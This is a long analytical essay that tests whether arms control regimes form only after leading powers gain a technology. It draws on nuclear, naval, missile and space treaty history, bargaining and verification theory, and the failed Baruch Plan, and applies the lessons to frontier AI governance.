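# Do international controls on powerful technology arrive only after the leading states are ahead? The record and what it means for frontier AI

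## What exactly is claimed, and how could it be tested?

A control regime is a set of agreed international rules, binding or not, that limits who may build, hold, test, sell or use a technology. Governments have written such rules for poison gas, nuclear weapons, missiles, landmines and weapons in orbit. Researchers and some AI companies now want something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their proposals face the old and widely accepted view that arms control rules come only once the leading powers have the technology, and that the rules then protect their lead.

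The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) makes this easy to believe. Article IX, in the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines nuclear-weapon states as only those that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so. Every other state that joins promises never to make or acquire such weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear plants. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline for achieving it.

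The political scientist Robert Trager writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that, as a rule, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". Trager bases a proposal on this for lethal autonomous weapons, which work without a human operator. A few capable states might have permission to develop and even stockpile the weapons, which would give them a reason to stop everyone else from doing so. States that abstained would get security guarantees. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* reports that disarmament talks in the twentieth century often depended on great-power agreement, and that critics called the process a "game" that was "institutionalizing the arms race".

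### Three claims inside one saying

The saying combines three claims that need different evidence. The *timing claim* is that control regimes form only after the leading powers have the capability. The *cause claim* is that they form then because the leaders are already ahead. The *terms claim* is that the rules preserve the leaders' advantage. All three look true of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is probably why people seldom separate them.

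The timing claim holds for poison gas, because governments signed the Geneva Protocol against it in 1925, after the armies of the First World War had used it on a large scale. The claim about cause looks weaker, because the main belligerents all had gas by 1918 and it is hard to see whose lead could have produced the Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) attributes such post-war efforts to public outrage.

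A regime can also come late without favouring the leaders. The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded in 1992, obliged every member to destroy its stocks, and the United States and Russia had the most to destroy. A sceptic could fairly reply that chemical weapons matter little to a country with nuclear ones, and that the ban took a cheap substitute away from everybody else. The terms claim therefore has to be about the whole balance of power between states, and examining one treaty will not settle it.

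The terms claim can hold even where the timing claim fails. Britain refused to ratify the original ban on dropping explosives from the air in 1899, but in 1907 it supported prolonging the ban because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy, which had made progress in aviation, opposed the extension. No aeroplane dropped a bomb in war until 1911, so Britain was supporting an early rule to protect its existing lead at sea.

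The cause claim depends on the timing claim, since a regime that formed before the leading states were ahead cannot have formed because of their lead. The terms claim does not depend on either of the other two.

### Four kinds of regime

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts arms control by the stage in a weapon's life at which a rule applies. HCSS (2022), a research centre in The Hague, uses a similar sequence of production, proliferation, deployment and use. Four kinds of control are enough here.

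| Kind | What states agree to | Example | Must a state hold the technology first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits among holders | Keep the weapon, cap the numbers or types | New START, on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Yes, by definition |
| Nonproliferation | Some states keep it, no new state gets it | NPT, 1968 | Yes, by definition |
| Full ban | Nobody develops, produces or stockpiles it | Landmine convention, 1997 | No |
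| Rules on use or testing | Owning it is allowed, certain uses or tests are not | Geneva Protocol, 1925; partial test ban, 1963 | No |

The last column matters because limits among holders and nonproliferation regimes can only come after somebody has the technology. They will always confirm the timing claim, so it can be tested only on full bans and on rules on use or testing. A nonproliferation regime also comes close to satisfying the terms claim by definition, since it lets some states keep what it denies to others.

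Regimes also end, which you can't see from a list of signed treaties. New START had ended by February 2026, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) already cites commentary on what comes after it. Full bans are losing members too. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025 was the first withdrawal from any humanitarian arms control treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland then left the landmine convention between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the war between Russia and Ukraine. None of these states is a leading military power. They left because they feared a stronger neighbour, a motive the saying doesn't address.

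### When does a state have a technology?

"Have" can mean at least three things. A state may be *able to build* a weapon, it may have *demonstrated* one in a working test, or it may have *deployed* it with its forces. In the timing claim, holding a capability means having demonstrated it.

Whether a control came early or late can depend on which date it is compared with. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. No army had used one in battle, so the ban came before deployment, and people who want early rules for other weapons cite it for that reason. But two laser weapons that could blind people had gone on sale earlier that year, and the United States had run a research programme that the Pentagon cancelled shortly before the negotiations. The ban therefore came after such weapons could be built. It probably also came after they had been demonstrated, though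 that depends on how reliable a sales brochure is.

A *preventive limit* is a rule agreed before any state has deployed the thing it limits. Such a rule need not contradict the timing claim, because a state may have tested the weapon without yet fielding it. The date of first deployment should also be recorded separately because it may affect whether a rule succeeds. The CNAS study draws on the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons already integrated into military operations tend to resist control. If Watts is right, a rule agreed after the first test but before the first deployment has a much better chance than one agreed ten years later, yet the phrase "after the leaders have it" covers both.

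Other scholars judge the timing of controls by a weapon's use in war. In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg distinguished regulation before a weapon has been used in battle, regulation while it is new and in limited use, and regulation after wide and sustained use. These categories suit bullets and gas. Nuclear weapons fit none of them well, because the United States used them twice in August 1945 and no state has used them since.

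### What would count against each claim

The strict claim, that controls arrive only after the leading states are ahead, is false if leading powers have even once foreseen and wanted a technology but agreed to limit it before any of them had demonstrated it. Most people who repeat the claim mean a strong tendency, though, which a single exception does not refute. Testing that tendency requires comparing how often early attempts at control succeed with how often late ones do.

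Dates alone cannot settle the causal claim. Evidence against it would be a long period in which one state was far ahead and no regime formed, a regime that formed just as the lead was vanishing, or records in which negotiators gave quite different reasons for agreeing. Regimes may also come late for other reasons. Florian Rabitz's *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) traces the failure of early rules to a collective action problem that eases with time. States are uncertain about a new technology and unequally able to exploit it, which puts robust cooperation out of reach early on. If that is right, regimes would come late even if no state's lead influenced the negotiations. "Ahead" is also ambiguous. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of almost everyone else and roughly in balance with each other, and either fact might explain why they agreed.

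Testing the terms claim means reading the rules and then checking what happened to the gap between leaders and followers. It would count against the claim if the leaders gave up more than the rest, or if the followers caught up under the regime. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the rules, which nobody can observe. Trager counts nine states with nuclear weapons today, four more than the NPT allows for, and credits the controls of the 1960s with preventing dozens more. The four extra states count against the claim, while the prevented ones support it.

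### Two traps

Some delay in controlling a technology is unavoidable, because nobody can draft a treaty about something nobody has imagined. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* describes a "classic pattern" in which law lags technology, and the pattern covers domestic law as much as arms treaties. A late control regime is therefore evidence about the role of power only where somebody could have acted sooner.

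Some technologies can be foreseen before anyone builds them. Physicists knew from the discovery of fission in 1938 that a bomb might be possible, more than six years before the first test, and Leó Szilárd spent part of that time urging colleagues to keep their results secret. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, accepts that arms control mostly concerns things at least one side already has, but finds that a failure of imagination doesn't fully explain this. States have occasionally restricted technologies in advance, and Canfil studies two obscure cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, alongside data on anticipatory agreements since 1850. If states can do this at all, we still need to explain why they rarely do.

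The other problem is that failed attempts leave no treaty to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diplomats try to control 10 technologies early and 60 late, and succeed 30 per cent of the time in both groups. They produce 3 early treaties and 18 late ones. A historian who looks only at treaties will find that 18 of 21, or 86 per cent, came late, and may conclude that early control hardly ever works, even though early attempts succeeded as often as late ones. A list of treaties can also understate how hard it is to act early, if diplomats make many early attempts and nearly all fail.

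The best-known failure is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe study it in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The United States had already tested and used the bomb and no other country had one, but no international regime followed. A lead is therefore not sufficient to produce controls, and a count of treaties would not show this because the plan never became one.

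Some attempts are still open. Trager reports that in December 2021, after eight years of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, governments agreed only to ten more days of discussion. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) recounts that in September 2025, 42 states declared a "need for urgent action", and the UN Secretary-General called 2026 decisive. There was still no treaty when Creutz wrote in May 2026, so it is too early to count this attempt as a success or a failure.

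### Why nuclear, missile and space technology

Nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and spacecraft suit these tests better than most technologies because explosions and launches can be dated and only a few states achieved them early. They are relevant to AI partly because they have both civilian and military uses. Reactors make electricity, and a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead. The sample is lopsided, however, because states had already exploded bombs and launched rockets before the main rules appeared. These cases can show how late regimes work and whom they favour, but they offer little evidence of how often early ones succeed. Judging that requires looking at preventive limits and the treaty record as a whole.

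Of the three, nuclear technology comes up most in discussions of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI. They cover four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz's main finding is that these writers mostly use the comparison for purposes that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be much alike.

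Hatz identifies three such uses. The first is to supply vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. The second is to warn. The failure of the Baruch Plan serves as a caution against proposals that lock in one country's advantage, and the many critics of an "IAEA for AI" point to the trouble that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has had with enforcement. The third is to make ambitious proposals easier to raise. Statesmen once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, so an international monopoly over the chips behind advanced AI is at least discussable.

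Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a RAND report that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further spread. This is a variant of the cause claim, in which the treaty depended on the two leaders becoming equals. It rests on two events, both involving nuclear technology.

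Writers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history acknowledge the weakness of the comparison. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about reasoning from a single case, and Toby Ord notes that history offers no counterfactuals. Hatz adds the differences that critics usually raise: AI is software, private companies lead its development, compliance is hard to verify, and no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz included only texts that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and derived recommendations for AI from it, so writers who think the comparison worthless were unlikely to be included. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence that they are right to use it.

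How well a nuclear model fits AI may depend on the kind of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks it could suit systems that threaten broad harm, take substantial resources to acquire and rely on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For dangerous AI that is easy to obtain, Vermeer looks to the rules for genetic engineering. It is also harder to tell whether a regime came before or after a capability when the capability is AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, points out that AI's strategic value is continuous, so there may be no single day on which a state acquires it, as there is for a nuclear test.

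## Why would states agree only once the leaders are ahead?

The claim that a lead causes agreement needs an explanation, because a lead would seem to make agreement less likely. The leading state gives up the most by accepting limits and needs them least. But rivals who both arm may end up in the same position relative to each other, only poorer, and governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Political scientists have several explanations for why agreements to avoid this waste are so rare and what eventually brings them about. Only some of these explanations include the leader's advantage as a factor in the timing.

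### Holding out for better terms

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied whether and how states agreed on international rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite photography. The states disagreed mainly about which arrangement to choose, rather than whether cooperation would benefit them. They were choosing from the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off. Power determined which arrangement they chose and helped determine whether a regime formed at all. No regime formed for broadcasting or satellite photography, because power was lopsided and the states shared no basic principles. Regimes did form for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle matters alone, and their rules changed when the balance of power changed.

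This supports the terms claim but casts doubt on the cause claim. A state that can get its way without a treaty has little reason to sign one, so a very large lead may prevent a regime. The evidence comes from communications, though, where a country that refuses to coordinate suffers interference and lost connections, while refusing to limit weapons does a country no such immediate harm.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains why agreement can be slow. In Fearon's model, two states must first choose between two possible deals and then keep the one they chose. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a favourite and can hold out in the hope that the other gives in. Until one does, both go without the benefits of cooperation. The deal will last only if the states care enough about the future, because the punishment for cheating is the loss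 of later cooperation. But caring about the future also delays agreement, because it gives each state more reason to hold out for the deal it prefers.

In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even when the states bargain in the least efficient way the model allows, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years instead of one, and about an 18 per cent chance of agreement within the first year.

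Fearon calls a state more powerful when it loses less by having no agreement. Such a state can hold out longer and tends to get the deal it prefers, while a weaker state accepts lopsided terms because having no agreement would be worse for it. So the terms can favour the strong whether the regime comes early or late. But a leading state that expects its rival to tire first should refuse to settle. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, reasoned this way in June 1955 when he wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished".

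One memo is weak support for a theory, and Fearon presents the history as a preliminary assessment. Matthew Evangelista, the historian of these talks whom Fearon cites most, concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. On that reading, they were not holding out for better terms. The two interpretations are hard to tell apart from outside because the leading state refuses a deal in both.

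States need a reason to stop delaying and agree. Fearon finds that governments in trade talks made their key concessions just before a deadline they believed in, such as the expiry in 1967 of the American negotiators' authority from Congress. In talks among many states, fear of being left out of a deal also discourages delay. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) stresses that it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show the superpowers how dangerous failing to agree could be. Weisiger thinks today's great powers have had no comparable scare. Each also worries that looking eager for arms control will invite demands for concessions elsewhere, for instance over Ukraine.

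### A lead that is shrinking

Power can shift while the talks go on, and a leader who expects to lose ground has a reason to want rules now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide something worth 100 a year. The leader can currently get 70 of it, but in ten years the rival will have caught up and the split will be 50–50. If both discount the future by a tenth each year, a permanent split of 63 to 37 is worth as much to each of them as the shares they would get without a deal. Competing also costs money, so both should prefer the permanent split. From the eleventh year, however, the rival could get 50, and nothing would hold it to 37. The leader expects this, so it has little reason to give up 7 a year now in return for a promise that will fail when the rival catches up.

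Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) argues that several routes to war share the same mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Dustin Tingley cites an argument by Streich and Levy that patience does not help, because a declining state has a stronger incentive to fight now the more weight it gives to the future. Fearon describes a related problem in which a state refuses a profitable deal because the deal would strengthen its partner, which could use that strength later. Retaliation in kind, the usual remedy for cheating, fails when the deal itself has changed who is able to retaliate.

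This is the best case for the cause claim, but it supports a narrower point than the saying. A leader feels no urgency to agree until it is about to lose its advantage, and by then the rival may prefer to wait for parity and better terms. An agreement that stops the rival from catching up avoids this difficulty, because the situation in the example's eleventh year never arises. This is lock-in, and it works only if the leader can tell whether the rival is complying.

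### Seeing enough without seeing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds its theory on that last condition. In its model, state A fears a new weapon that state B could build. In each period the two divide a disputed good worth 1. A either makes B an offer or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to invest in the weapon.

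If B's investment succeeds, everybody finds out, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A may not learn of the attempt, though it is more likely to if B has allowed monitoring.

Under a deal B does not arm, and A offers B more than its present strength would win. If A catches B cheating, the better offers stop. When B stays closed, A has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Such a deal without inspections is possible if and only if

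δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλP − k

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what 1 received next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| k | What that investment costs B | 0.05 |
| P | Prize: how much better off B is once armed than when A punishes it | 3 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | 0.3, then 0.05 |
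| S | Surplus: the value both sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict | to be worked out |

P is shorthand for the prize, which Coe and Vaynman write as the difference between two values. The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by investing. Investing has a 0.1 chance of bringing a prize of 3 next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27 today, and it costs 0.05, so the expected gain is 0.22. The left-hand side is what B expects to lose by investing. The most A can offer B for not investing is the surplus S. B forfeits S if the investment succeeds, since everyone then knows B invested, or if it fails and A detects it.

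With a detection chance of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.333 times S, so S must be at least 0.66 to outweigh a temptation of 0.22. If the detection chance falls to 0.05, the expected loss drops to 0.1305 times S, and S must be at least 1.69. For scale, the disputed good is worth 10 over all future periods. If the two states would otherwise fall into an arms race that destroys value worth 1, then S is 1, and the deal holds at the higher detection chance but fails at the lower one. The deal needs a detection chance of at least about 0.16 to hold.

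The required surplus also rises with B's skill. If B's chance of success per period rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the required surplus at a detection rate of 0.3 rises from 0.66 to 1.24, and the prospect of a race costing 1 would no longer deter B.

The alternative to a deal also has to be bad enough to make one worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman's appendix gives a formula for the case where A would tolerate B's arming. A deal then avoids only the waste of B's own spending, worth about 0.26 in this example, and A would need to detect more than nine in ten of B's attempts to arm.

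B does not yet have the new weapon when the two sides make their bargain, and the condition does not require A to have it either. The theory therefore allows states to agree before the leaders are ahead, wherever cheating is easy to see. It does offer another reason for regimes to come late. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance much more when the limit is zero. Caps among states that are already armed should then be easier to reach than bans among unarmed states.

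If spying and satellites are not good enough, B can let inspectors in. In the model, if inspections were harmless, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because B could open up until A was satisfied. But inspectors who count missiles may also learn how to hit them, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. The two can then agree only if some level of inspection is strict enough to deter B from cheating and limited enough that A would not rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain.

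### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test this on three very different settings. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life, although it looked as if Iraq had something to hide. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Washington was backing plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request endangered the regime.

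That evidence explains the obstruction well. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off the 2003 war would have been avoided. This is harder to accept, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have been satisfied by proof that Iraq had disarmed.

The naval treaties between the world wars limited weapons that states could monitor without inspections. The Washington treaty of 1922 set battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. It provided for no inspections, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty saw "no real doubt as to the facts in such matters". The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. Conscripts could become soldiers quickly and civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so checking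 compliance would have required intrusive inspection. Britain refused this, partly because its own stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and France might have stopped believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack if it had seen how low.

The treaty limited states that already had the weapons, so it is not a test of the timing claim. Its ratios froze the existing ranking, which is consistent with the terms claim. But Britain, for generations the strongest naval power, accepted equality with the United States, whose building programme threatened to overtake it. The shifting-power argument fits that concession better than the idea that the leader imposed its will. Japan later abandoned the system after political changes at home.

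Both superpowers understood the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report warned that freer inspection would leave the Soviets fewer places to hide but would also disclose more American secrets. Nikita Khrushchev, quoted by Fearon, told the American envoy Averell Harriman that inspectors would spy as surely as a mouse goes for cheese. The two sides reached agreements where neither had to admit the other's inspectors. Each could detect the other's nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which helps explain why the partial test ban of 1963 succeeded after six years of talks on a complete ban had stalled over inspections. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks produced limits in 1972, a change that Coe and Vaynman credit to better spy satellites.

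The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty included inspections because satellites could easily lose track of the small, mobile missiles it banned. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed after negotiators limited inspectors' access and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was banned without revealing the design of other missiles.

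These three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes them important, but it does not show what share of failed agreements the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, not at random from all the occasions when states might have agreed.

### Weapons that look like ordinary goods

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look at two properties of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. A battleship does not look like a freighter, but an enrichment plant for reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little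 about the rest of a country's forces, while inspecting a drone factory might reveal a great deal.

Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 weapon technologies, which make 29 cases because some change category over time. Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 are all hard to distinguish and widely integrated. States have reached only one agreement in this "dead zone", as Vaynman and Volpe call it: the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Where technology is hard to distinguish but confined to a few uses, agreements are possible if states accept intrusive inspection, as with nuclear energy. Some scholars explain the NPT as collusion between the superpowers, but collusion also depends on members being able to tolerate inspection. Sixteen cases, including warships and aircraft, are easy to distinguish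 and widely integrated. For these, states have mostly relied on their own intelligence or allowed inspectors only limited access.

The theory implies that some technologies are easiest to control while they are young. In the first years after 1957, satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from possible weapons. The treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit dates from 1967. By the 1980s, both armies and businesses used satellites, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons had failed or were about to fail. The spread of satellites through the civilian economy had made agreement harder to reach.

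In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. Later it put missiles in silos and built separate, larger rockets for space. By 1971 American intelligence could tell the two apart, and Vaynman and Volpe say this is why SALT I did not need inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe's explanation of SALT I competes with Coe and Vaynman's, although Jane Vaynman co-wrote both. They grant that satellites improved, but say the change in the rockets had little to do with better cameras. Fearon says the main obstacle was haggling over which missiles to count, and many scholars point to the rough equality of the two arsenals by then. These four explanations could all be true, so SALT I is poor evidence for any one theory, including the theory that the leaders agreed because they were ahead.

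The classification has its own weaknesses. Only two cases, rockets after 1970 and early space technology, fall in the most favourable category, and the researchers who assigned the categories already knew how the talks had ended. The 1971 intelligence estimate gives the rocket case some independent support. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because verifying limits on it would probably mean opening up the systems themselves. They suggest that rules on behaviour may work better there than rules on possession.

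### An opponent who is hard to read

Political change can also lead to an agreement even when the weapons and the monitoring stay the same. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including those that victors imposed on the defeated. She argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled government or public unrest makes a state less sure what its rival wants. This is surprising because most scholars regard uncertainty as a cause of conflict.

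The reason depends on what the states believed about each other beforehand. Some rivals already trust each other to hold back and see no need for a treaty. When one becomes harder to predict, the other hedges by putting their understanding in writing, usually with light monitoring. Other rivals expect cheating and have no agreement. If they become less sure that the other side will cheat, a deal becomes worth the risk, provided it comes with strict inspection.

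Some invented numbers show how the second route works. Suppose a state gains 10 from cooperating if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival cheats. Inspections halve the loss from cheating but take 1 from the state whether or not the rival complies. A state that is 90 per cent sure of being cheated expects to lose 8 without inspections and 4.5 with them, so it does not sign. If its certainty drops to 50 per cent, it expects to break even without inspections and to gain 1.5 with them. It would then do better to sign an agreement with inspections, though it still has no reason to trust the rival.

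Vaynman's opening example is again the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and a lost midterm election. The two leaders signed the treaty in December.

The explanation from political uncertainty is compatible with the one from inspection technology. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet leadership dropped its objections to inspectors after deciding that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence. This was a new leadership, and an older one might never have reached that judgement. But governments change all the time and arms control remains rare, so political uncertainty can at most explain when an agreement becomes more likely.

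None of these explanations gives the saying quite what it needs, and the dates they imply differ:

| Explanation | When a regime should form | What a large lead does |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over terms | When holding out stops paying, for example after a scare or before a real deadline | Delays agreement and tilts the terms |
| Shifting power | When the leader sees its lead shrinking, unless the rival prefers to wait | Removes the urgency while it is secure |
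| Transparency-security trade-off | As soon as states can detect cheating at a tolerable risk, even before the weapon exists | Nothing directly |
| Dual-use technology | While military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart, or the uses are few | Nothing directly |
| Political uncertainty | After a change that makes a rival harder to read | Nothing directly |

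## Why did the first plan to control nuclear weapons fail?

The years from 1944 to 1949 are a good test of these explanations. The United States was far ahead in atomic energy, and for four of those years it was the only country with a bomb. Even so, people close to the top of its government proposed handing the technology to an international body.

### Appeals before the first test

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the earliest attempt, while the bomb was still being developed. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the work and start talks on controlling it. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". He did not explain how anyone would check compliance, or what would happen to the existing plants. Bohr thought he had influenced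 Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mainly made Roosevelt think he might be a security risk.

Two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, argued in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start a race with the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test.

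Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind several times. In December 1944 he wanted to share nothing without a real return, such as freer politics inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945, when he was about to retire, he proposed that the Soviets not build a bomb. In exchange, the Americans and British would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use their own bombs. His proposal was fairly close to the bargain in the NPT, which was signed 23 years later.

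### What the international authority would have owned

In January 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Stalin's agreement. To prepare the American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946.

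The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national atomic industries, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore and run every plant capable of making bomb material. It would also do its own weapons research, because the consultants thought it would fail to recognise a threat if it fell behind the science. Countries could run power reactors under licence, using fuel treated to make it useless for bombs, which scientists at the time wrongly thought was possible.

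Ownership by an international authority is easier to enforce than inspection. If no state may run a uranium mine, finding one proves a violation, whereas an inspector at a legal mine has to work out where the ore is going. The authority would also have spread its plants across several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized those on their soil, none would gain a large lead. The plan depended on uranium being scarce, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer workable, as Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

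President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with friends in Congress, to present the plan. Baruch's version would leave much of the mining and refining to private companies, and the authority would own only the activities dangerous to world security. He also added swift punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", a warning that Williams (2005) thinks proved all too accurate. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

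| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end, once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking | An authority that owns the dangerous plants and licenses or inspects the rest | A committee under the Security Council |
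| Punishment | By the Security Council, without a veto | By each state under its own laws, and the veto stays |

### Why the order mattered

If the American plan had broken down halfway, the United States would already have known where the Soviet uranium and laboratories were, and the Soviet Union would have stopped its own weapons work. The Americans would still have had their bombs and the factories that made them. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have abandoned the plan and lost little. Even if both countries had carried out the whole plan, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union would never have finished one.

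Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, criticised the plan in 1946. He argued that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue.

Soviet secrecy had considerable military value. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet territory. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have helped them find targets. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviets had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans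 without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union, which makes this an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off.

The Soviet proposal put the risk on the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs within three months with little means of knowing whether a Soviet programme was continuing. They were also sending their soldiers home while Soviet troops stayed in Europe. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, that is why they refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls. Each government wanted the other to act first, and neither could convincingly promise to follow.

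In public, Baruch fought hardest to remove the veto over punishing violations. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real punishment would be war, and a veto could not prevent that. Soviet officials still had a reason to keep the veto, because the Americans and their allies dominated the United Nations. One of their scientific advisers expected that any control body would be "in reality, probably… American". At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council was enough to stop the plan.

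### Who or what was to blame?

Writers on AI, including Boudreaux and colleagues, usually blame the plan's failure on its unequal terms. When the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* first attacked the plan in detail, its writers asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators also argued that talks could not be fair while one side could use its monopoly to coerce the other.

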